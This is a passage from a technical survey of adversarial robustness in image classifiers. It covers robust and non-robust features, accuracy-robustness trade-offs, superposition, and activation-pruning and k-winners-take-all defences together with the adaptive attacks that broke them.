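Let Δ be the set of allowed perturbations. A feature is useful if ρ, its correlation with the label, is positive. It is robust if γ, the correlation left after the worst perturbation in Δ is applied to each image, is also positive. If a faint texture has a correlation of 0.5 and an attacker can shift its value by 0.8 on any image, γ is −0.3, so under attack the texture indicates the wrong class on average. Such a feature is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only ρ, so a network learns both robust and non-robust features.

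Ilyas and colleagues built two altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set to separate robust features from non-robust ones. For the "robustified" version, they adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and treated its penultimate activations as the robust features. For each training image, they picked another at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent until its penultimate activations roughly matched those of the first. They gave the resulting image the first image's label. Because the starting image was unrelated to that label, any feature that the robust network ignores should be useless for predicting labels in the new set. They then trained a new network on these images without adversarial training. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the activations of a normally trained network.

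| Training | Clean (%) | Robust, $\ell_2$ 0.25 (%) | Robust, $\ell_2$ 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Ilyas and colleagues tried up to 2,500 PGD steps and a Carlini-Wagner loss, and robust accuracy at the smaller budget levelled off at about 48%, so a weak attack probably doesn't explain the gain. Restricting the features in the data can therefore make an ordinarily trained network more robust. But the new network has lower clean accuracy than the network that supplied the features, and less than a third of its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5. The procedure also needs an adversarially trained network and uses its whole penultimate layer, so the result doesn't show that masking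 some activations of a finished network would give the same benefit.

The relabelled set tests whether non-robust features carry real information. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image, again within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, to make a normally trained network classify it as a chosen target class, and then gave the image that class's label. To a person, nearly every label in this set is wrong. A new network trained on the version with random targets still classified 63.3% of the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

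In a stricter version, each class had a fixed target, so that every cat, for example, was labelled "deer". A network that relied on what people see in these pictures would call a clean cat a deer and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7%, while guessing would score 10%. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, the network scored 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the stricter one. A defence that removes non-robust features is likely to lose some clean accuracy, because these features help on ordinary images.

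### Disputes over the relabelled images

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) suggests another possible explanation for the result with random targets. With random targets, the visible content of an image has no connection to its new label. If the attack moves a robust feature slightly towards the target, say from −1 to −0.9, the feature becomes faintly correlated with the new label, and a network may learn that correlation. Goh found that robust features could explain at least 23.5% out of an accuracy of 88%. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had designed the fixed-target version partly for this reason. In that version, a feature that moves from −1 to −0.9 still goes with the wrong label, so leakage cannot raise accuracy on clean test images, which makes the 43.7% better evidence than the random-target result.

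*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran trained ten extra ResNet-18s and searched for perturbations that fooled the target network while those ten still gave the right label. At a budget of 8/255, this attack succeeded on 98.6% of images, but only 0.8% of its perturbations transferred to a newly trained ResNet-18, compared with 52.1% for PGD. A network trained on the relabelled images from this attack classified only 2.5% of clean test images correctly.

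With PGD images at 8/255 and fixed targets, Nakkiran's network reached 23.7% accuracy on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, so it had learned more from the visible content than from the perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues report that their own networks learned more from the perturbation at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. How much a network draws on non-robust features in this experiment seems to depend heavily on the kind and size of the perturbation.

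A toy problem from the same comment has no non-robust features in its data. The images are all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1, noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and a wrong label on 10% of them. A simple linear classifier can tell the two colours apart under any perturbation up to 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it had memorised the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data. The vulnerability came from overfitting, so stopping training earlier would fix it better than any feature mask.

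Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, which is enough to mean that fixing the bugs in a network won't make it robust. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer between networks, and that a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images. This fits their view that attacks transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features. Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was distilling the old one. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiment works across architectures, so the new network cannot be copying weights, and that copying features is what they had proposed.

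Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that differs from it only on inputs that aren't real images, so every dataset has non-robust features under the definition. Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) points out a related problem, that a feature can be the sum of a useful, robust part and a useless part that an attacker can move freely. The sum counts as useful and non-robust, even though its useful part is robust. Engstrom and colleagues agree that their definition allows this, but argue that such sums can't explain the fixed-target result, because the attack would flip only the useless part, and the network would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label and fail on clean images.

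An activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs passed through a ReLU (a function that sets negative values to zero), so it can mix robust and brittle parts. A mask that removed such an activation because it moves under attack would discard the robust part along with the brittle one.

### A problem where selection closes the gap

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a two-class problem simple enough to calculate by hand. The input has one strong feature, which equals the label ($+1$ or $-1$) with probability 0.95 and its opposite otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean of $3/\sqrt{d}$ times the label. With $d=10{,}000$, that mean is 0.03 times the label.

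The strong feature has a correlation of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 with the label, while each weak feature has a correlation of only 0.03. But the average of 10,000 independent weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 1 for each feature alone. The expected value of this average is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign gives the right label with probability 99.87%.

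An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label. The average of the weak features then lies three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and its accuracy drops to 0.13%. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94 and keeps its sign. The middle row below shows the most accurate rule without an attack, which weights all 10,001 features by the evidence they carry in clean data.

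| Rule | Clean (%) | Attacked, budget 0.06 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the weak features' average | 99.87 | 0.13 |
| Best combination of all features | 99.95 | 0.6 |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95 | 95 |

Selecting the strong feature closes the gap completely, at a cost of about five points of clean accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that this tradeoff applies to every classifier. A classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$ at this budget, where $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature. For $p=0.95$ the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

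The strong feature and the weak ones disagree on about 5% of clean inputs, where the weak features are right, and on about 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong feature is right. These two groups of inputs look exactly alike, so a classifier must treat them the same way. If it follows the strong feature on such inputs with probability $q$, it adds $0.05q$ to its clean error and $0.95q$ to its robust accuracy, so the gain in robust accuracy is 19 times the increase in clean error.

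Whether a feature is worth selecting depends on the perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.01, the average of the weak features is still right in 97.7% of cases and is more accurate than the strong feature. At 0.02 it is right in 84.1%, and at 0.03 it is no better than chance. A mask tuned for one budget may therefore discard features that are worth keeping at a smaller one.

Selecting the features that change least would fail in this example, because the attacker shifts the strong feature and every weak feature by the same 0.06. The selection rule has to compare the shift with the feature's signal, which is 1 for the strong feature and 0.03 for a weak one. Plots of single weak features wouldn't reveal the attack either, because each feature moves by just 6% of its standard deviation and the damage comes from 10,000 of these small shifts in the same direction.

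Selecting features by their correlation with the label works here, and Tsipras and colleagues report a similar result on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A classifier that used only the features most correlated with the label was robust without adversarial training. Adding more features raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

Adversarial training can make this selection on its own. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, when the weak features have a mean of at least $4/\sqrt{d}$, a support vector machine (a type of linear classifier) trained with the ordinary loss reaches over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Trained with the adversarial loss, it reaches an accuracy of $p$ on both at any budget below 1, and a mask added afterwards could not improve on that.

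Training against attacks may also weaken a feature without dropping it. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, where the classifier's weight on each independent direction is the mean divided by the variance. Adversarial training learns the true means but replaces a variance $s$ with

$$s_r=\frac{s}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda}+\frac{s^2}{4}},$$

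where $1/\lambda$ tends to grow with the budget. If $1/\lambda=0.1$, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19, while a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. The classifier's weight on the first direction falls by about a sixth, and its weight on the second falls to a fourteenth. A small variance makes a direction attractive in clean data, because a small difference between the classes is then easy to detect, but the attacker needs only a small shift to reverse it. Graded weights suit this problem better than a choice between keeping and removing.

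### Separated classes and the limits of learning

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, doubted that photographs resemble the Tsipras model. For each image in four datasets, they found the nearest training image of a different class, measuring distance by the largest difference in any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10 the smallest such distance was 0.212 between training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image. An attacker is usually allowed to change each pixel value by at most 0.031, and so could turn two images of different classes into the same picture only if they were within 0.062 of each other. SVHN had the smallest distance of the four datasets, 0.094, after they set aside three duplicated or noisy images.

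If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that picks the class with the member nearest to the input is perfectly accurate at any budget below $r$. On CIFAR-10, an attacked image would lie at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any other. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods, not from the task.

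The two theorems are compatible because they assume different data. In Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, the classes overlap because Gaussian distributions have no outer edge and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. Yang and colleagues' theorem assumes that every possible image is at least some minimum distance from images of other classes, and that the classifier has access to all possible images. A real classifier has only its training images, and the training image nearest to a new photograph of a cat may well show a dog.

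Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and not the full distribution. This caveat matters because data from the Tsipras model would also pass their test easily. Suppose 50,000 examples were drawn from that model, each with 10,000 weak features. With so many Gaussian values, any two examples of opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, which is more than 60 times the attacker's budget. Yet no classifier for that problem can be both highly accurate and robust. The distances on CIFAR-10 therefore rule out one obvious obstacle, near-identical images with different labels, but they cannot show that photographs are free of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

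Their training experiments help show where the gap between clean and robust accuracy comes from. An adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 reached 99.84% clean and about 93.5% robust accuracy under PGD-10 on its training images, but 83.51% and 43.51% on test images. The gap was about 6 points on images the network had seen and 40 on new ones. Dropout, which randomly disables activations during training, helped with TRADES, raising robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% with little change in clean accuracy. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. With plain adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy but slightly lowered robust accuracy, so it does not improve robustness in every case.

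More data isn't a complete remedy either, since the synthetic images in Wu and colleagues' experiments raised both accuracies without narrowing the gap.

A robust classifier may also exist but be impossible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a constructed family of data distributions. Each distribution has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. But any learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family. Clean accuracy is easy because the sign of one fragile coordinate reveals the label in every distribution, whereas a robust classifier has to infer the label from the other features.

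For photographs, nobody has proved that the clean-robust gap is unavoidable at a budget of 8/255, or shown that a classifier can learn to close it from the available data. People are the usual example of classifiers that are both accurate and robust, although Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore brittle features. A network with high robust accuracy on training images can still fail on new ones, and a feature-selection rule that works on training images may fail in the same way.

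### Small mixtures in every neuron

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, propose that ordinary training learns mostly good features but slightly spoils each one, whereas the accounts so far divide features into good and bad. They model an image as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary plus noise, $x=Mz+\xi$, where the columns of $M$ are the patterns, $z$ contains mostly zeros and $\xi$ is the noise. For a two-layer network with ReLU activations, they prove that gradient descent gives each neuron a weight vector with a large useful part and a small "dense mixture" of very many patterns. A clean image contains too few patterns to activate the mixture noticeably, but an attacker can activate it by adding a little of all its patterns at once.

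Suppose there are 10,000 patterns at right angles to each other, and one neuron for each. Every neuron has weight 1 on its own pattern and 0.003 on each of the others, and it outputs zero if its total input is below 0.1. A clean image with 25 patterns of strength 0.2 adds at most 0.015 to a neuron's input through the small weights, which is too little to activate it. An attacker then adds 0.005 of every pattern, a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.5. Each neuron receives 0.005 from its own pattern and about 0.15 from the rest, which is enough to activate all 10,000 neurons. Without the small weights, each would receive only 0.005 from the perturbation, too little to activate it.

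According to Allen-Zhu and Li, adversarial training mainly removes these mixtures, without learning new features or discarding old ones. They compared the weights of the same neurons in AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 before and after adversarial training, and found them closely aligned, with a typical cosine similarity above about 0.8. In the example above, the mixed and pure weight vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so a small change in direction could make a large difference to robustness. However, the proof covers only two-layer networks and this kind of data, and the close alignment in deeper networks could also have other explanations.

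Under this account, the remedy is to change the weights rather than mask activations. Every neuron is slightly contaminated, so there are no clean ones to select, and removing a neuron also removes its large useful part. Setting weak responses to zero does stop small perturbations, provided the mixtures have gone from the weights. Linear classifiers can't apply such a threshold, and on the data Allen-Zhu and Li study, they show that these classifiers can't resist the attack even though they classify clean examples well.

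### Features that share activations

Another account concerns how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has activations by giving each feature its own direction across several activations, an arrangement called superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the activations as $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1. Reading out feature $j$ then gives

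$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The sum is interference from other features whose directions aren't at right angles to $v_j$. On ordinary images, few features are active, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, in a combination that real images never contain, so that their interference adds up.

For example, three features can share two activations if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each pair has a dot product of about −0.5, so raising one feature by 0.2 lowers the readout of both others by 0.1. If a defence sets the first activation to zero, it erases the first feature. The other two then lie in opposite directions, so the network can no longer represent both at once. No mask on the two activations can remove the third feature and leave the others intact.

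Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea in small linear networks that represent many classes with few activations. They used the class directions to calculate the best attack and found that PGD's perturbations matched it closely, with cosine similarities from 0.92 to 0.97. This match is limited support for the idea, because PGD should find nearly the same direction in any linear network, with or without superposition. Their transfer result is stronger evidence. As the feature directions of separately trained networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. They also report the expected pattern in vision transformers with a narrow layer before the classifier. They consider superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

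Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that store up to 100 features in 20 hidden units, they increased superposition by making the features rarer, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition. But vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number.

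Gorton and Lewis could test only half of this on a real network, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a ResNet directly. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a large learned set, on ImageNet models of varying robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust models' activations more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage, the autoencoder used an average of 126 directions to represent a clean image, 128 for an image attacked with FGSM, and 351 for one attacked with PGD.

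The jump under PGD fits the idea that attacks combine many small interferences, and it resembles the more even spread of activations that Bai and colleagues found. But an autoencoder may need more directions just because attacked activations are unlike those it was trained on. It is also unclear which model Gorton and Lewis used, because they call it a ResNet-18 but give its layers 256 to 2,048 channels, which are the widths of a ResNet-50.

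It is unclear how much superposition affects the penultimate layer of a CIFAR-10 network. An ImageNet ResNet-18 must fit 1,000 classes into 512 activations, so some class directions have to overlap. A CIFAR-10 network has only ten classes, so each can easily have its own direction, but the network may store many finer features. A ReLU also acts on each activation separately, which gives single activations a special role that arbitrary directions lack.

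If superposition matters, a defence should select directions in activation space, which masking single activations can only approximate. The approximation should be better in an adversarially trained network, where Gorton and Lewis's results suggest that fewer features share each activation. In a normally trained network, masking one activation is more likely to damage several features.

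## Keeping only the largest activations

The simplest way to choose activations is by size. A small activation adds little to any logit, so a network can usually do without it, and dropping it removes one path from the pixels to the output. Two early defences used this rule. Stochastic activation pruning keeps each activation with a probability that increases with its size, and k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest ones. Both seemed to make networks more robust until other researchers attacked them using better estimates of the gradient.

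### Random pruning in proportion to size

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treated the defence as a game between the attacker and the network. The best strategy in such a game is often random, so they made the network choose afresh, for every image, which activations to use. In a layer with activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$, each draw picks activation $j$ with probability

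$$p_j=\frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}.$$

The network draws $r$ times with replacement, sets every activation that it never drew to zero, and scales up the others to

$$\frac{h_j}{1-(1-p_j)^r}.$$

The denominator is the probability that activation $j$ survives. With activations of 6, 3 and 1 and three draws, the survival probabilities are 0.936, 0.657 and 0.271. Dividing by these probabilities raises the activations to 6.41, 4.57 and 3.69 when they survive, so their averages over many prunings are still 6, 3 and 1.

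This limits what pruning can do at the penultimate layer. The logits are weighted sums of that layer's activations, so if an attack has pushed the margin to −0.25, the expected margin after pruning is also −0.25. Dhillon and colleagues acknowledge that a linear network would behave the same on average with or without pruning, so any real gain has to come from the non-linear layers.

The method needs no retraining. Dhillon and colleagues applied it to a normally trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, making as many draws in each layer as it had activations. They attacked the pruned network with repeated steps of 1/255, averaging the gradient over ten random prunings at each step. They also attacked the undefended network and tested the resulting images on the pruned one.

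| Budget | Undefended network (%) | Pruned, attack computed on pruned network (%) | Pruned, attack computed on undefended network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 1/255 | 66.3 | 82.0 | 75.2 |
| 2/255 | 50.1 | 80.2 | 67.0 |
| 4/255 | 31.0 | 76.7 | 50.8 |

At 4/255, the pruned network's robust accuracy was at most 50.8%, because a white-box attacker can use the attack in the last column, which ignores the pruning. The attack that takes the pruning into account does less damage, leaving accuracy at 76.7%, compared with 31.0% without pruning. Dhillon and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise and computation involved in attacking the pruned network. They also found that a single-step attack grew stronger with more draws, and estimated that 1,000 draws for 512 images would take about six hours on eight GPUs. The time this takes doesn't make the network robust.

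The iterative attack also took very few steps, only four at a budget of 4/255, because the number of steps was the budget divided by the step size. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ran their attacks for between 100 and 10,000 steps. Against pruning, they averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step and fixed the exploding gradients caused by the defence dividing by numbers very close to zero. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015, slightly less than 4/255, and to 0% at 0.031, about 8/255. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten random runs, accuracy at 0.031 was below 10%.

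Athalye and colleagues used their own implementation, so the 9% and the 76.7% aren't exactly comparable. But both groups averaged over ten draws, so averaging alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The extra steps and the repaired gradient probably mattered at least as much.

The numerical fault may also help explain why none of the other kinds of randomness that Dhillon and colleagues tried, including dropout and Gaussian noise on the weights or activations, worked nearly as well as pruning. They didn't know the reason. Dropout and Gaussian noise don't divide by a survival probability that can be almost zero, so the attack's gradients may have been more accurate against them. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Dhillon and colleagues also pruned weights at random with the same kind of division, and that gave no clear robustness.

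### How a hard top-k rule makes the loss jump

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to break the gradient on purpose. They argued that adversarial examples may be unavoidable in an accurate classifier, so a defence could try to make them hard to find instead. They replaced every ReLU in the network with a function that compares all the values $y$ in a layer:

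$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values in the layer},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The sparsity ratio γ, usually 0.1 or 0.2, sets $k$ as a fraction of the layer's outputs. The last block of a ResNet-18 outputs 8,192 values for a CIFAR-10 image, so with γ = 0.1 the function keeps 819 of them.

A ReLU also selects activations, but an activation enters or leaves at zero, so the output changes without a break. Under k-winners-take-all, an activation enters when it overtakes the smallest winner. If activation $j$ replaces activation $i$ when both equal $c$, the input to the next layer jumps by

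$$c\,(W_j-W_i),$$

where $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the weights that lead out of the two activations. A smaller $k$ means a higher $c$ and usually a larger jump. The jump can then change the winners in the next layer, and so on through the network.

For example, suppose an attacker can change one pixel by an amount $t$ between −0.03 and 0.03. The pixel determines three activations, $1-t$, $0.98+t$ and $0.98-2t$, whose weights in the margin of the true class are 2, 3 and −4. With $k=1$, only the largest activation contributes to the margin.

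| $t$ | Activations | Winner | Margin with $k=1$ | Margin with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | 1.03, 0.95, 1.04 | third | −4.16 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1.00, 0.98, 0.98 | first | 2.00 | 1.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.98, 1.00, 0.94 | second | 3.00 | 1.20 |

At $t=0$ the first activation is the largest and the margin is $2(1-t)$. Its slope is −2, so an attacker increases $t$ to lower the margin. After a step of 0.02, the second activation is the largest, the margin has risen to 3.00, and the slope is +3, so the next step takes $t$ back to 0. PGD with this step size alternates between these two points forever and never reaches the adversarial example at $t=-0.03$.

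With a ReLU, all three activations count and the margin is $1.02+9t$. The gradient points the right way everywhere, and the lowest margin within the budget is 0.75, so there is no adversarial example. In this case, the hard selection both created the adversarial example and hid it.

Xiao and colleagues argue that such a network can still be trained with gradients because the jumps are dense as the image changes but rare as the weights change. A small weight update switches the winners for only a few training images, so the loss summed over the whole training set hardly jumps. They also prove that in a sufficiently wide random layer, different images have no winners in common with high probability, so the network can fit their labels almost independently.

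Xiao and colleagues tested ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031, and reported robust accuracy as the lowest accuracy under any of several attacks. With ordinary training and γ = 0.1, k-winners-take-all raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 13.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.9% to 89.3%. With adversarial training, it raised robust accuracy from 43.6% to 50.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 83.5% to 78.9%. Both accuracies dropped sharply when the ratio γ was below about 0.1.

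Xiao and colleagues knew that attackers had broken earlier defences with BPDA, but they expected it to fail here because the errors of a smooth approximation would build up over the layers. They also noted that white-box attacks did more damage than transfer attacks, even when the transfer attack came from a separately trained copy of the network. In the pruning results, transfer attacks did more damage than white-box attacks, which is a warning sign of gradient masking.

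The black-box attack in that comparison may also have been weak, which makes the comparison less reassuring. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that the attacker in these tests did not adapt to the defence or query it. More generally, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can depend on gradient masking without showing any of the usual signs.

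### Estimating the slope over a wider region

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues first ran PGD against a k-winners-take-all network for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated strongly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the network's margin as they moved an image in a random direction. The margin stayed roughly constant between jumps to new levels, all within a change of 0.1% of the pixel range.

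A gradient computed at one point describes only the plateau that the point is on. An attacker can get around this by measuring the loss at points farther apart. In the three-activation example, the margin is 3.03 at $t=0.03$ and −4.16 at $t=-0.03$, so the attacker should decrease $t$ even though the gradient at 0 points up.

An image has too many pixels to test one by one, but random changes to all of them work in the same way. Let δ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The average loss around an image, $\mathbb{E}[L(x+\delta)]$, is a smooth function even if $L$ jumps, and one can estimate its gradient from loss values alone:

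$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[L(x+\delta)]\approx\frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\delta_j\,\big[L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\big].$$

Each pair of points on opposite sides of $x$ adds weight to the direction in which the loss is higher. The jumps now help the attacker because they make the differences in loss larger.

Tramèr and colleagues used $M=20{,}000$ points with a standard deviation of 8/255 and repeated the estimate for 100 steps, for a total of two million points per image. They propose finite differences of this kind in the text, but their formula averages the network's own gradients at the random points. The two methods are not equivalent for a function that jumps, because the gradients on the plateaus don't account for the jumps.

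The attack left the defence with almost no accuracy on adversarial examples. Bai and colleagues later retested both defences on their own ResNet-18s, using an averaged PGD attack with 100 steps for k-winners-take-all and EOT for pruning.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Tested by | Robust accuracy before (%) | Robust accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, ordinary training | Tramèr and colleagues | 13.1 (original claim) | 0 |
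| k-winners-take-all, adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50.0 (original claim) | 0.16 |
| k-winners-take-all | Bai and colleagues | 50.72 (PGD-20) | 16.72 (averaged PGD-100) |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Bai and colleagues | 46.35 (PGD-20) | 19.98 (EOT) |

The 0.16% is the most damaging figure, because adversarial training gives a ResNet-18 with an ordinary ReLU a robust accuracy of over 40%, and adding k-winners-take-all removed nearly all of it. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same effect in several defences and attribute it to the attack used during training. If PGD can't find adversarial examples on a jagged loss surface, the network trains on images that are too easy and doesn't learn to resist a stronger attack.

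The retest by Bai and colleagues reduced accuracy less, perhaps because they kept 20% of the values in each layer instead of 10%, or because their version of the attack was weaker. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so their 16.72% doesn't contradict 0.16%. Their stated settings are for adversarial training, which would explain why the pruned network kept 19.98% accuracy when Athalye and colleagues had reduced theirs to 0%. Plain adversarial training in the same study reached 46.50% under PGD-20, so pruning hadn't improved on it even before the stronger attack.

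Bai and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness of both defences to randomness. That is true of pruning, but k-winners-take-all is deterministic. Averaging works against it by smoothing out the jumps in the network's output.

### Why size is a poor sign of reliability

Both rules favour activations that are large on the input image, which the attacker chooses. Bai and colleagues found that attacks generally raised the activations of normally trained networks, which suggests that a large activation on an attacked image may be large because of the attack. A rule based on size would then preserve some of the attack's effect.

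The five-channel picture of a cat shows how this can happen. The attack changed the activations to 1.6, 1.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7, and the network answered "dog". Keeping the three largest would restore the correct label, with a margin of 0.80, because it removes the strongest dog channel, the fifth. But if the attacker adds 1.4 to channel 4 instead of 0.7 each to channels 4 and 5, channel 4 rises to 1.6 and survives the selection, and the margin becomes −0.04. Whether an attacker can do this in a real network depends on the earlier layers, but selecting by size gives them a reason to concentrate the change in fewer channels.

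Bai and colleagues also counted how often each channel was active in the two defended networks. The channels that were rarely active on clean images, roughly those ranked from 350 or 380 to 500, were still much more active on attacked images. So neither rule removed the activations that the attack had added.

Dhillon and colleagues tested selection by size without randomness, though on weights rather than activations. They kept the largest weights in each layer and permanently set the others to zero. With light pruning, the network was about as vulnerable as before, and with heavy pruning it lost accuracy on clean inputs. Selection by size gave no protection because, they explain, the attacker can compute an accurate gradient for the pruned network and perturbations still pass through the remaining weights.

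Fahradyan and colleagues found that removing the four largest activations in a small vision transformer made its predictions less stable under attack. An activation's size therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether it is safe to keep or remove.

The failure of k-winners-take-all can't be attributed only to ranking activations by size, because the method also made a hard selection in every layer. Any rule that ranks activations separately for each image and cuts off those below a threshold can produce similar jumps, even if it ranks them by a better measure than size. A mask that stays the same for all images doesn't cause these jumps, and neither does one whose weights change gradually with the input.

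### Sparse activations in 2025 and 2026

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) tests sparsity without a hard choice of winners. It uses sparse principal component analysis, which learns a fixed set of directions that each depend on only a few pixels. The classifier receives only the image's coordinates along these directions. The projection is linear and the same for every image, so a small change to the input cannot switch which directions are used, and the gradient stays intact. If the classifier is also linear, the worst possible loss of margin is exactly ε times the sum of the absolute pixel weights, as long as no pixel reaches the limits of its range. The paper reports better robustness than with ordinary, dense components. This is evidence that sparsity can help without masking, although the method selects directions in the input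 and not activations inside a deep network.

*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) studies networks whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. Many of their input gradients are zero, and the paper credits this sparsity with limiting attacks. It measures gradient size to rule out masking, but that check isn't enough. In the three-activation example, the slope at the starting point is −2, which is far from zero, yet an attacker who follows it moves in the wrong direction. An attack that doesn't use gradients would be a better test.

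*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) inserts sparse autoencoders into two language models, Gemma-2 9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. The fewer directions the autoencoder keeps active, the less well attacks transfer between the original and altered models. Autoencoders in early layers give the most protection, while those in deeper layers do worse on both robustness and clean performance. But the paper relies mainly on transfer attacks, as Xiao and colleagues did for their black-box tests of k-winners-take-all networks, which also resisted transfer well. An attack may fail to transfer only because the two models have different weaknesses.

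There is also evidence against making activation functions increasingly abrupt. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares adversarially trained networks whose smooth activation functions differ in how sharply they bend. Robustness improves until the largest second derivative is between about 4 and 10, then declines. The pattern holds across several architectures, training methods and datasets, and the CIFAR-10 comparison on ResNet-18 uses AutoAttack. The paper doesn't cover functions that jump, such as k-winners-take-all, but the decline gives no reason to expect that an even sharper change would help.

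## Weighting channels by their importance to the predicted class

The classifier's weights show which class a channel supports, but the size of its activation doesn't. A defence could therefore use the weights to strengthen the channels that support the correct class and weaken the rest. The correct class is unknown at test time, so the defence has to predict it from activations that an attacker may already have changed. If the prediction is wrong, the defence strengthens the channels that support the wrong class.

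Two defences from 2021 weight channels by their importance to the network's prediction. Channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), by Bai and colleagues, uses the single most likely class, while channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS), by Yan and colleagues, uses the two most likely classes together. Both groups had found that attacks over-activate some channels even in adversarially trained networks. Both defences build the weighting into the network before adversarial training, so the other layers can adapt to it.

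### An auxiliary classifier that rescales the channels

CAS adds a small module after one of the network's inner layers. The module averages each channel's grid to a single activation $h_k$, and a linear classifier turns these averages into one score per class:

$$a_j=\sum_k M_{jk}h_k.$$

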